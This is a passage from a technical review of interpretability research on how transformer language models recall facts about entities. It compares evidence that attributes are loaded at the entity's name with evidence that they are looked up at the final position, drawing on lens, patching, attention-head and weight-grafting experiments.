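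An arbitrary identity code couldn't produce this result, but a name can itself hint at the answer. In a separate test on facts about people, the probes scored 0.44 on the starting vector of the name's last token and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. The layers clearly add information, but a good deal of the score comes from the name.

### A readout without a relation

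Rohweder and colleagues went on to remove the relation from the readout. Their entity lens places an entity in the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and decodes

$$\text{EL}(e) = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[J_i s_e]$$

Here $s_e$ is the entity's state and each $J_i$ is the Jacobian for another entity of the same type, such as another country. The lens scores every word in the vocabulary, and the researchers check how highly it ranks the model's answer to a question that was not used to build the lens.

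A contrastive version subtracts the other entities' states to bring out what is distinctive. Its results depend heavily on which entities it subtracts. For a group of French people, "French" had a median rank of 47 when all eight comparison people were non-French and 665 when all eight were French. The plain version's results hardly changed.

Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the contrastive lens's score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is easy to decode when the entity readily evokes the answer. To test this without the lens, they let the model write freely about each entity and recorded whether the correct attribute came up.

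| Relation | Attribute comes up in free text | Attribute in the lens's top five |
|---|---|---|
| City to country | 96% | 71% |
| Athlete to sport | 69% | 36% |
| Landmark to country | 56% | 30% |
| Person to university | 32% | 0% |
| Country to capital | 29% | 42% |
| Company to headquarters | 23% | 2% |
| Country to currency | 20% | 3% |
| Person to father | 11% | 1% |

On this evidence, loading is selective. The lens usually finds a city's country at the city's name, but it rarely finds a country's currency at the country's name. The figures for fathers are less informative, because the table counts correct answers and a model of this size will not have learned who many people's fathers are. It has very likely learned most currencies, so currency is a better example of a stored fact that the lens doesn't find at the name.

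The lens could still miss attributes that a state contains. Its prompt is about what an entity is known for, and Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that a state may well contain a person's gender even though nobody is known for it. Universities are a problem for another reason, which is that many of their names begin with "University" and the methods score only the first token.

The strong correlation between relations also does not hold for individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between the lens's ranking and the linear map's was only 0.24. One reason is that the last few tokens of a name can trigger associations with the wrong entity. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, it ranked "Jewish" and "Israel"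 highly, which fits the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. In both cases the model seems to have loaded real associations that belong to another entity with the same surname.

Rohweder and colleagues also compared Geva and colleagues' attributes rate with the faithfulness of the linear maps. A higher rate was not noticeably associated with more faithful maps in any of the seven models. The correlation was close to zero in four and clearly negative in two, OLMo (−0.40) and Gemma 2 9B (−0.55). A state can contain many related words without containing the particular attribute that a question requires.

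Another approach estimates how much a model knows about an entity without decoding any one fact. According to Hochman and colleagues, Gottesman and Geva (2024) found that a probe on the middle-to-late layers at the name can do this before the model generates any text. Such a probe could help predict where a model will fail, but it could work even if the facts weren't loaded yet. A signal of how familiar the name is might predict the number of correct answers just as well, and a model that looked up every fact later could also have that signal.

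### How much one vector can hold

Selective loading would have a simple cause if the hidden state had no room for more. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives an estimate of the room a model needs. For N entities with R relations each, its construction packs all R attributes of an entity into a vector with

$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

dimensions. The number of relations matters far more than the number of entities. Doubling the relations roughly doubles the dimensions, while doubling the entities adds only a fixed amount for each relation. With a million entities, a relation takes up about 80 to 120 dimensions, depending on the base of the logarithm. A hidden state in LLaMA 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the construction would fit a few dozen relations into it.

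Trained models can pack facts more tightly than this formula implies. The researchers trained one-layer models on 4,096 entities with up to 16 random facts each, and 128 dimensions, or 8 per relation, were enough for perfect recall. Real facts also overlap, which should save more space. For example, someone born in Hamburg probably speaks German. A large model has to use the same vector for grammar and predicting the next word, but these numbers give little reason to think it lacks room to load dozens of attributes.

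In these small models, training produced vectors that contained the facts. A linear map could read each attribute from the entity's vector, and the MLP only selected the one the relation specified. To check this, the researchers froze the MLP and replaced the vectors with ones encoding different facts. The model retrieved many of the new facts without further training.

A second set of models had entity vectors fixed at random values, which forced the facts into the weights. These models also learned all the facts, but needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations. Both arrangements therefore work, and training stored the facts in the vectors when it was free to change them. However, the entities here were single tokens, and a large model usually has to combine several tokens into an entity before it can load anything about it.

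When the vectors were too small, 78 to 84 percent of the errors gave the right entity's attribute for the wrong relation, as if a model answered a question about Merkel's birthplace with her party. Such errors are expected when packed attributes interfere with each other. In a comparison at similar accuracy, these mix-ups made up 84 percent of errors in the models with trained vectors and 39 percent in those with random ones. The same pattern in a large model would suggest that it packs attributes this way, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

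An entity's vector doesn't have room for every chain of facts. To answer any question like "Who is the mother of the wife of this person?" directly from the vector, a model would have to store an answer for every pair of relations. With 16 relations, that means 256 answers for two steps and 4,096 for three. The number of dimensions required grows as $R^k \log N$ for R relations and k steps, so a model can't load everything that follows from a name, even if it stores single facts efficiently.

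### Freezing the name after a few layers

Hochman and colleagues asked how many layers of processing at the name a model needs to answer a particular question. They took 2,000 prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, from the dataset Geva and colleagues used. Each prompt had a one-token answer that the model got right.

The earliest layer after which the entity's state could be frozen without losing the answer was, on average, layer 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen, counting from layer 0. Some prompts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

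They then looked for layers before that point that the entity could skip. Suppose the question is about Merkel's mother tongue. They might pass Merkel's state through layer 4 and then straight to layer 8, while the layers in between process the state of Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", Merkel's state could skip those layers. The search starts from the name's initial vectors and repeatedly takes the longest jump that preserves the answer, until no further processing is necessary.

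The remaining path usually contained several layers, on average about five in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer retrieves a fact, which fits with neurons in several layers adding small contributions. They also describe the process as non-contiguous. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of the paths skipped at least one layer, but in LLaMA only 33.1 percent did, and the rest ran through consecutive layers.

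When the researchers let the search continue to the last layer, they found a second path for 80.1 percent of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These second paths were longer and ended much later, on average around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, the early part of one path also worked with the late part of the other. A more thorough search might find more paths, but it is unclear whether the models use any of these alternative paths in an ordinary run.

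### A loaded attribute or only an identity

Hochman and colleagues take the freezing layer as the point where the attribute is available. As noted earlier, however, the state may hold only a finished identity code. Even if it does contain "German", the model may have retrieved that in response to the question, since most of the prompts state the relation before the entity.

Some of the paper's results fit the identity reading rather well. In one test, the researchers kept the state from the freezing layer in all later layers, but replaced the states in the earlier layers with those of another entity. If the frozen state contained the whole answer, this should have made little difference, yet LLaMA failed in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56.05 percent. Later positions seem to have also needed something from the name's earlier layers, before the attribute was supposedly complete. Interference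 may account for part of the failure rate, since the earlier layers were sending information about the wrong entity.

About 15 percent of all paths, main and alternative, also failed unless later positions could read the correct name at layer 0. Layer 0 contains the tokens' starting vectors, which hold much less information about the entity than the vectors at later layers. Hochman and colleagues call these failures unexpected under their hypothesis. They are less surprising if the model sometimes carries the name to later positions and looks up the fact there.

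Hochman and colleagues tested whether the states along a path contained the entity's identity. Using a method called Patchscopes, they inserted each state into an unrelated prompt that normally leads the model to write a name. The model wrote the full name for only 12.9 percent of the main paths in LLaMA and 9.1 percent in Qwen, and they infer that recall often happens without a distinct identity stage. That inference seems premature, because a state could distinguish Merkel from everyone else without enabling the model to write "Angela Merkel" in a different context.

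The early freezing layers are also hard to reconcile with the attributes rate, which kept rising well into the upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J. If LLaMA and Qwen behave similarly, most of the enrichment that the logit lens detects comes after the name needs no more processing, and the answer doesn't depend on that enrichment. The difference may come partly from what the researchers measured. Geva and colleagues counted how often attention delivered the answer, while Hochman and colleagues only required the model to produce the answer by any route.

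### Differences between model families

Causal tracing and the first enrichment experiments used only GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated both kinds of test on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. It used 100 prompts that the model answered correctly, and its version of the attributes rate also counted words with a similar meaning.

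In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, causal tracing showed the familiar large effects from early MLPs at the last entity token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, early attention sublayers had large effects instead. Deleting the output of early attention at the name also substantially reduced the number of related words in these two models. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models rely more on attention than on MLPs to recall facts.

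A third test doesn't support that ranking. The researchers restored the entity's state in a noisy run but kept one sublayer's output damaged. In Qwen, a damaged MLP removed 83.55 percent of the benefit of restoring the state, and damaged attention removed only 8.25 percent. Choe and colleagues plausibly suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention sublayer. But the MLPs are clearly important in Qwen too, and the paper's appendix describes both kinds of sublayer as contributing.

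Attention still mattered more in Qwen when Choe and colleagues used entities with only one token, so its role in joining the tokens of a name together does not explain the difference. They also compared MLP size, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary, and none of these explained it either.

A model's family is only a rough guide to how much early attention matters. LLaMA-3.2-3B lost many related words when the researchers deleted early attention, and early attention also had a clear effect in GPT-2 Large. The DeepSeek models in the study are distilled versions of Qwen or LLaMA models, and they mostly behave like the models they come from.

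These differences are less relevant to the timing of recall than the test with one-token names, because a model could load facts early with either early attention or early MLPs. Both act at the last entity token before any later text can influence it. When the name was a single token, the token right after it, where the relation begins, had a larger effect on the answer in every model. Choe and colleagues suggest that a one-token name leaves too few positions for the model to accumulate what it knows, so more of the recall takes place at the next token.

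## What does the model still look up once the question is known?

Suppose a model has already loaded "German" at the "kel" of "Merkel" when it reads "mother tongue is". It predicts the next word from the final position, so it still has to move information there from the name and favour Merkel's language over her party or birthplace. If the model has loaded only her identity, it also has to look up "German" before it predicts the next word.

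### The relation reaches the final position first

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when information reaches the final position. Blocking attention from that position to the entity's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in lower layers. Information about the relation arrived before information about the entity, regardless of which came first in the prompt.

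Agarwal found the same order by moving hidden states between prompts. To test for the relation, Agarwal took the final-position state from "The official language of France is" and inserted it at the same layer into "The capital of France is". If the answer changed from "Paris" to "French", the state at that layer determined the relation. To test for the entity, Agarwal instead used the state from "The capital of Japan is" and checked whether the answer became "Tokyo".

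Three of Agarwal's eight prompt families ask for facts (capitals, official languages and chemical symbols). The other five ask for word forms, such as the plural of "cat", or opposites. Agarwal counts the relation or the entity as in control from the first layer where more than 40 percent of patches succeed, provided the same is true at the next tested layer.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation in control from layer | Entity in control from layer |
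|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The gap of 10 to 16 layers depends on the threshold. If half of the patches have to succeed, it shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, but the relation still comes first in every model.

Agarwal also tested prompts that differ in both relation and entity, inserting the final-position state from "The official language of Japan is" into "The capital of France is". When the state was inserted in the late layers, the models tended to answer "Japanese", so it already determined the answer. When it was inserted in the middle layers, they tended to answer "French". At the layer where this effect was strongest in each model, 79 to 86 percent of answers combined the inserted relation with the original entity, and at most 11 percent repeated the other prompt's answer.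 By the middle layers, the final position specifies that the answer should be a language, but not yet which country's language.

The states at "France" must have been general enough to support answers to more than the capital question, because they also led to "French" once the final position specified a language. This happened even though the model had read "The capital of" before it reached "France" and could have loaded only "Paris" there. The model would give these answers if it loaded several attributes at the name, or if it kept only France's identity there and looked up the language in its upper layers.

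Agarwal's claim of "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge" has the same ambiguity. The successful early patches at the entity's position show only that the country's identity is available there. The model could compute "Paris" in later layers at the "France" position, or at the final position after the country's identity reaches it. Delayed routing is well supported, but the experiment can't show when the model obtains the knowledge.

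The test does give a rough deadline for information to move from the entity's position to the final position. In the late layers, patches at the entity's position changed the answer in only 2 to 4 percent of cases, so nearly all the information needed from the name had already reached the final position. Patches at the final position became the ones that changed the answer at about layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, which leaves about a dozen layers for a lookup there, but only at about layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, which leaves about four. A lookup at the final position therefore seems less likely in Qwen, unless enough information about the entity arrives earlier without showing up in this test.

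He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* that Qwen3-8B relies on attention in the second half of its layers even when it only has to repeat a name from the prompt. The late arrival of the entity therefore does not by itself show that the model is looking up a fact.

### Copying an attribute or looking it up

Geva and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the vector that each attention sublayer adds at the final position and checked whether the top word matched the model's eventual answer. They call a match an extraction event. In GPT-2, attention produced at least one in 68.2 percent of prompts, while the MLPs did so in 31.3 percent.

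The attention figure fell to 30.2 percent when the final position couldn't attend to the entity, and to 31.5 percent when it could attend only to the entity. When the final position could attend only to itself and the last entity token, the figure was 44.4 percent. Much of the information required for attention to deliver the answer is therefore at those two positions.

If facts are loaded early, we would expect extraction events, in which the attribute is already recognisable when it leaves the attention sublayer. But nearly a third of prompts had no such event in attention. In those cases, an MLP may have looked the attribute up, or several components may each have contributed too little to rank it first.

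Even an extraction event doesn't show that the attribute was in the hidden state at the name. What one attention head adds to the final position is

$$h = \sum_k A_k\, x_k W_{VO}$$

where $x_k$ is the hidden state at position k, $A_k$ is the attention weight on that position, and $W_{VO}$ is a matrix of the head's own weights. The matrix may pass on "German" from the state at "kel", or it may produce "German" from Merkel's identity, which would be a lookup.

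Geva and colleagues found signs of such lookups. They applied the matrices to the starting vectors of the name's tokens, before any layer had added information, and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each head. In 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head's list included the right attribute. In GPT-2, these associations spanned 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45, and some heads encoded hundreds of them.

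Few of these matches are likely to be coincidences. GPT-2 has 25 heads per layer, so for each token of a name, one layer's heads list at most 250 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. However, a common answer such as "English" would turn up by chance more often than a rare one. The starting vectors also already contain a few associations, which a head might only amplify. In a normal run, the heads read enriched states rather than starting vectors, so the test only approximates what they do.

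Extraction is therefore probably part copying and part lookup, but the lookup isn't fully on demand because the question can't change its result. The state at "kel" is the same whatever text follows, and $W_{VO}$ is fixed, so their product is fixed too. The relation can only change the attention weight, which determines how much of the product reaches the final position. If a head's matrix links Merkel to "German", the head also promotes "German" when the question is about her birthplace.

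### Adding up partial answers

Geva and colleagues describe the final position as using the relation to query the name. Chughtai and colleagues found that the relation has much less influence on what heads take from the name than this description suggests. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. For each head, they calculated how much its output raised or lowered the score of every possible next word. Because that output is a sum over positions, as in the formula above, they could separate the name's contribution from that of the relation words.

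Some heads, which Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads, draw more than ten times as much support for the answer from the name as from the relation. One of them, in layer 22, adds support for "basketball" when Michael Jordan is the entity, even if the prompt asks which country he is from. The researchers found only a handful of heads whose attention to the name changed sensibly with the question, and all of those dealt with countries.

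After "is in the country of", relation heads instead raise the scores of many countries, and the correct one no more than the others. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model named the right sport about as well as before. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLPs at the final position behave much like relation heads, raising the scores of many words of the right kind without singling out the correct one.

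Added together, these contributions can single out an answer that none of them identifies alone. With invented numbers, the scores for Merkel's mother tongue might look like this:

| Word | From the name | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| politician | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| French | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The model adds up what it associates with Merkel and what it associates with languages, and "German" is the only word that scores highly on both. No component has to combine "Merkel" with "mother tongue", whereas Model B, the toy model of on-demand retrieval, needed a neuron that fired only when the entity and the relation were both present.

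This scheme predicts that the runners-up will include other facts about the entity and other answers of the right kind, and they do. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. For the sport Tom Brady plays, it ranked "football" first, "golf" third and "quarterback" fifth.

All four mechanisms contribute to the correct answer. Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18 percent of its score to subject heads, 24 percent to relation heads, 27 percent to mixed heads and 30 percent to MLPs, after leaving out several components that lowered the score. They also blocked each group's direct effect on the output, a method they chose to limit compensation by backup components. Blocking any group worsened performance on every relation they report, but by very different amounts. For sports, blocking the subject heads increased the loss, a measure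 of prediction error, by 17 percent, and blocking the MLPs increased it by 483 percent.

The subject heads fit early loading best, since they supply attributes whether or not the prompt asks for them, but they could still be looking up some of those attributes. When the researchers applied one of the heads that handle countries to the state at "Michael Jordan", its top words were "Jordan" and "Nile", not "USA". That head seems to respond to the word "Jordan" rather than to anything the model has loaded about the basketball player.

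The relation heads and the MLPs don't fit either account neatly. They act only once the relation is known, but they add a list of possible answers rather than a fact about the entity. If the MLPs looked up facts on demand, their combined direct effect at the final position should favour the correct attribute. In Pythia 2.8B it did not, which is evidence against such a lookup in that model, although the researchers examined only part of what MLPs do. Their prompts also mostly concern well-known facts with short, common answers, which may be the facts a model is most likely to load when the entity is named.

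The result was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model from the same family. A head in layer 26 attended only to the relation words but still favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation words from attending to the name, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. So information about the athlete must have reached the word "sport" before the head read it there. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that another head copies the athlete's attributes to that word. But the result would be the same if the model looked up the fact at "sport", where it combines the entity with the relation.

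*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) traces relation information back to heads and tokens in a similar way, but uses natural sentences instead of templates. Popovič and Färber trained linear probes on four Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters. The probes had to tell which of five relations a model was completing, using what each attention head added just before the answer. They were right about 90 percent of the time, and about 65 percent when limited to what the heads took from the last token of the entity's name. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

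Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from outside the name, as the additive account predicts. The 65 percent is harder to explain if heads take the same information from the name regardless of the question. The relation may influence the heads more in these models than in Pythia. But the entity also provides clues to the relation, because a sentence about a bridge is more likely to say what it crosses than who its mother is. The prompts also showed the whole sentence with the names blanked out before the model filled them in, so the model could have already read the relation when it processed the name.

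Popovič and Färber also calculated which tokens supported each of the probe's decisions. In an example about a bridge over a river, the highest-scoring tokens included "crosses" and "Bridge". They caution that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation, so the scores can't show which tokens the model uses to find the answer.

### Swapping in weights that contain a new fact

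All of these experiments follow information through a model whose weights stay the same. Nief and colleagues instead ask at which positions the weights need to contain the fact. In their weight swaps, which they call dynamic weight grafting, the weights of component c, such as one layer's MLP, at position t are

$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{old}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{new}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

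where "old" and "new" mean before and after the model learned the facts, and γ is a table of zeros and ones that the researchers choose. The model processes the text one token at a time, and the program loads the chosen weights before each token and restores the old ones afterwards.

Nief and colleagues needed new facts that the old model couldn't have learned, so they generated 1,000 film credits with real actors and invented films. In one, Sarah Alexander and Annette O'Toole star in *The Day*, a science fiction film from 2028 set in Amberview. Each credit appeared in ten short training texts, half written like news articles and half mostly as questions and answers. The main test was a prompt such as "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with", which the model should continue with "Annette".

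The four models were GPT-2 XL (48 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). In the main test, the name comes first, so the relation can't influence how the model processes the name.

| Positions with new weights | Result |
|---|---|
| Name only | Some recall, apparently strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Final position only | Some recall, much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
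| Name and final position | Nearly as good as new weights everywhere, in all four models |
| Everywhere except the final position | Near zero in three models, much better in GPT-2 XL |
| Everywhere except the name and final position | Near zero in all four models |

When the new weights are used only at the name, every later position uses weights from before the model learned about the film. If the model still answers "Annette", it must have loaded that answer, or something that leads to it, at "Sarah Alexander". The old weights could then extract it, presumably because they already do this for other facts. This is strong evidence that early loading can happen.

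When the new weights are used only at the final position, the model processes "Sarah Alexander" as it did before it learned the credit, so nothing it computes at her name can link her to this film or to Annette O'Toole. A correct answer must come from weights that act at the final position, after the model has read the relation. This is some of the most direct evidence that language models can look up a fact on demand.

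New weights at the relation words had little effect on their own. When the test used new weights at "starred in a movie" but not at the name or the final position, recall was close to that of the old model. For these facts at least, the lookup doesn't seem to happen as soon as the relation becomes clear.

In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, recall also nearly disappeared when every position except the last had new weights. Those positions included the name, so whatever the models loaded there was of little use without new weights at the last position, unless the new weights in between interfered. GPT-2 XL could often answer without new weights at the last position. Nief and colleagues suggest that positions between the name and the end may extract the fact from the enriched name and pass it on.

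### Learning the task or learning the fact

New weights at the final position could help without storing any film credits. During training, the model also learns that an actor's name follows this kind of sentence. That might help it extract a co-star it has loaded at the name, or make it more likely to guess a common first name.

In a few sampled outputs from Llama, with new weights everywhere except at the name, the top candidates were almost all first names or the beginnings of names. In one case, the correct answer, "Lindsay", ranked sixth with a probability of 2.4 percent, while "Michael" had 9.3 percent. This general knowledge was clearly enough to produce the right kind of answer, but it only weakly favored the correct one.

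Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, a known weakness of language models, to separate the task from the fact. A model trained on sentences where Tom Cruise comes before Josh Hartnett usually can't name Cruise when a prompt starts with Hartnett. The researchers trained one model on pairs in a single order and another on both orders. The first model had learned the form of the task, but not the fact in the direction needed for a prompt starting with Hartnett. They then used components from the second model at the first model's final position.

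In Gemma and Llama, replacing only the MLPs and the attention output matrices recovered nearly all of the improvement that came from replacing the full attention and MLP sublayers. The output matrices turn what the heads have gathered into an update to the hidden state. Most of the recovery came from components in the last quarter of the layers. Both models had already learned the task, so these weights probably added the particular fact. This result is much closer to model B than Chughtai and colleagues' finding that MLPs raised many possible answers without favouring the right one.

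Nief and colleagues were surprised that the attention output matrices mattered so much. In the earlier formula, each head's $W_{VO}$ is the product of a value matrix, which acts at the name, and a slice of the output matrix, which acts at the final position. Changing the output matrix can therefore change which attribute a head produces for a given name. The new facts may partly be stored in the same way as the associations that Geva and colleagues found in attention heads, but Nief and colleagues did not try to interpret the weights they identified.

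The lookup also depended on how the model processed the name. In another experiment, the researchers started from the original model and added components trained on the task or the fact. The upper MLPs and output matrices at the final position worked best when the attention weights at both the name and the final position were also trained on the task. Even on-demand retrieval therefore seems to need some preparation at the name. This preparation may make the actor's identity available in a form the final position can use.

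### How far the two routes are sufficient

Nief and colleagues write that either route alone can be sufficient. This is true for some models and sentences, but it depends on their generous definition of success, which requires only that the right answer be among the model's top five predictions. With a stricter cutoff, each route alone does worse, while the two together still come close to full performance.

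In a second version of the training, the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth and mixed in ordinary web text and film reviews so that the models would forget less of what they had learned before. The overall pattern was the same, but the name alone or the final position alone recovered less. A model may therefore need both more often when the new facts make up less of its training.

These results fit the idea that each route raises the right answer's score a little and the two effects add up to put it near the top. They don't prove it, because some answers may require the routes to interact. This may happen in Pythia, where new weights at the final position alone had a weak effect and new weights everywhere else had almost none, but new weights at both the name and the final position restored most of the recall.

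The same pattern appeared when both actors were invented, and when the researchers shuffled the casts of real films so that the new credits contradicted what the models might have learned. Results were also similar when the prompt was a question and answer ending in "An actor named" instead of "with". That prompt mentions the relation before the actor, though, so the test with new weights only at the name is weaker evidence about early loading there.

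The prompt "Sarah Alexander starred in The Day with" gives the model a second entity, the film's title. Using new weights only at the title was not enough to produce the co-star. Using them at both the title and the final position improved recall in all four models compared with the final position alone. Using them at both the title and the actor's name, rather than just the name, helped GPT-2 XL, made little difference in Llama and Pythia, and hurt Gemma. Loading more information earlier doesn't always help, perhaps because some combinations of old and new weights disrupt the model.

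### Facts from pretraining

The models learned most of their facts in pretraining, the long initial phase of training. They learned these credits afterwards, in a short period of fine-tuning that went through each credit's ten texts ten times. Some of those texts closely resembled the test prompts. A fact such as Merkel's mother tongue, by contrast, may appear in hundreds of different contexts during pretraining. Fine-tuning could favour a quick change near the output, whereas repeated exposure in varied contexts might favour loading the fact at the name. If so, the experiments would overstate how often models look facts up on demand.

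Nief and colleagues also used somewhat more natural data, training Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five paraphrases of each. New weights at the name and the final position again restored nearly all of the recall, while new weights everywhere else did no better than the old model. Each route alone was weaker than it had been with the invented credits. The texts are more varied than the templates, but the model still learned the facts in fine-tuning, and its original training data may have included some information about the films.

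Researchers could apply the method to facts from pretraining by using two of Pythia's released training checkpoints, one from before the model learned a fact and one from after. But the model would also have changed in many other ways between the two checkpoints, and their weights might not work well together.

For now, the best evidence linking these results to pretraining comes from models that appear in more than one study. GPT-2 XL seems to load the invented credits at the name more effectively than the other three models, and Geva and colleagues often saw attention deliver facts from pretraining in the same model. In Pythia 2.8B, new weights at the final position had only a weak effect on their own, and Chughtai and colleagues found that the MLPs there don't favour the correct answer. In both models, the results for new facts are broadly consistent with those for facts from pretraining.

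Much of the evidence that made early loading the usual account comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. Lookup at the final position was much stronger in the newer Gemma and Llama models than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Nief and colleagues suspect that newer models have more expressive attention, but the four models also differ in training data, depth and other design details. If the difference extends to facts from pretraining, early loading may be less typical of current models than the older studies suggest.

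## Does asking the question first change what is loaded?

The question can affect the hidden states at the name in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", but not in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", where it comes after the name. In the first sentence, the model has already read "mother tongue" when it reaches "kel", so it could load "German" there without loading her party and birthplace. The accounts therefore make different predictions about this pair of sentences.

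| Account | At "kel", name first | At "kel", question first |
|---|---|---|
| Early loading of a fixed bundle | German, politician, Hamburg | The same |
| Early loading shaped by context | German, politician, Hamburg | Mostly German |
| On-demand retrieval wherever name and relation first meet | Identity only | Identity and German |
| On-demand retrieval at the final position only | Identity only | Identity, perhaps with the relation |

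As with the toy models, selective loading and an early lookup would both put "German" at "kel" in the question-first sentence. The name-first sentence would distinguish them, because only a model that loads early also has "German" at the name in that sentence.

### What the comparisons of word order measured

Geva and colleagues divided their prompts into those that began with the entity and those that mentioned it later, and repeated their attention knockout on each group. In both GPT-2 and GPT-J, they found that information about the entity moved to the final position in the same range of layers for both groups, so reading the relation first did not make the entity's information arrive noticeably sooner.

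Blocking attention to the relation words did more damage when those words came first, but this probably has little to do with facts. GPT-style models depend heavily on the first position in a prompt, whatever token is there. Across all prompts, blocking the relation words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J cut the answer's probability by about 20 percent if the researchers also blocked the first position, and by less than 5 percent if they left it open. Blocking the entity also looks more harmful when the entity comes first, for the same reason. Effect sizes are therefore hard to compare between the two orders, but the layers where the effects occur are more reliable.

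Knockout can't show how many attributes the state at the name contains. The two groups also contained different prompts, so the comparison didn't test the same facts in both orders.

Hochman and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort prompts by whether the entity or the relation came first, and compared the two orders using their freezing method. They found no strong trend. In LLaMA, the name seems to have needed processing up to a later layer when it came before the relation, but Qwen showed no such difference. The LLaMA result would make sense if a model finishes processing the name sooner when it has to prepare only one attribute. But few prompts put the entity first, and the researchers say the small sample may explain the lack of a clear trend.

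A model may also postpone the lookup even when it could retrieve the fact at the name. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studied prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", mainly in the smallest GPT-2 model. They used 15 countries in 15 templates and applied the logit lens at the final position. The country's name became prominent there at layer 9 (counting from 0), and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

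Two attention heads, one in each of these layers, attended mostly to the country and wrote its name at the final position. According to Lv and colleagues, a late MLP then pushed the prediction towards the capital. They report that larger models, up to the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, work in broadly the same way. This resembles on-demand retrieval, even though the model had read "capital" before "France" and could have had "Paris" ready at the name. However, the head in layer 9 also turned some countries directly into capitals. It could do this even from a country's starting vector, so the link between country and capital was stored in the head's weights. A lens at the final position also can't rule out that "Paris" was already present at "France".

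In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) started with prompts that name the entity first, such as "Given banana, the color of this food is". From about layer 4 to layer 15 of Mistral 7B, the hidden states at the last position depended only on the relation, and after that they depended on the entity as well. The researchers then inserted the relation-only states at the last position of prompts that name an entity but ask nothing about it, such as "Given banana,". For most of the 22 relations, Mistral and a Llama 2 model of similar size gave the right answer about as often as with the full question. The exceptions included relations such as a company's chief executive.

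The state at the name can therefore support an answer even when the model has not read a question. Likewise, Agarwal's patches changed "Paris" to "French" even though the models had read "capital" before the name. Neither result shows whether the models had already loaded the entity's attributes at the name or had only identified the entity and looked up the attributes later.

None of these experiments tested the same fact with the question first and with the name first, examined the model's state at the name in each case, and checked which other attributes that state contained. The closest evidence comes from prompts that put a year, rather than a question, before the name.

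### A year before the name

Some facts change over time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single answer until the text gives a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* calls such a date an anchor. Its prompts have the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The year comes before the name and the relation comes after it, so the model's internal state at the name could depend on the year but not on the relation being asked about.

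The four models, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families, had seven to eight billion parameters. The researchers kept facts whose answer changed between 2010 and 2020, if the model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers. Each query followed five solved examples, none of which shared its year, entity or relation.

To test whether the year had changed the state at the name, the researchers copied that state between prompts that differed only in the year. In the Ronaldo example, they would replace the state at his name in the 2020 prompt with the one from the 2010 prompt. In all four models, this raised the score of the answer for the year the state came from and lowered the score of the answer for the prompt's own year. The scores of answers for other years hardly changed. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

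If the model loaded the same set of facts about Ronaldo every time, swapping one copy for another would have no effect. Patching usually replaces the person's identity along with the attributes, but that problem doesn't arise here because both prompts name the same person.

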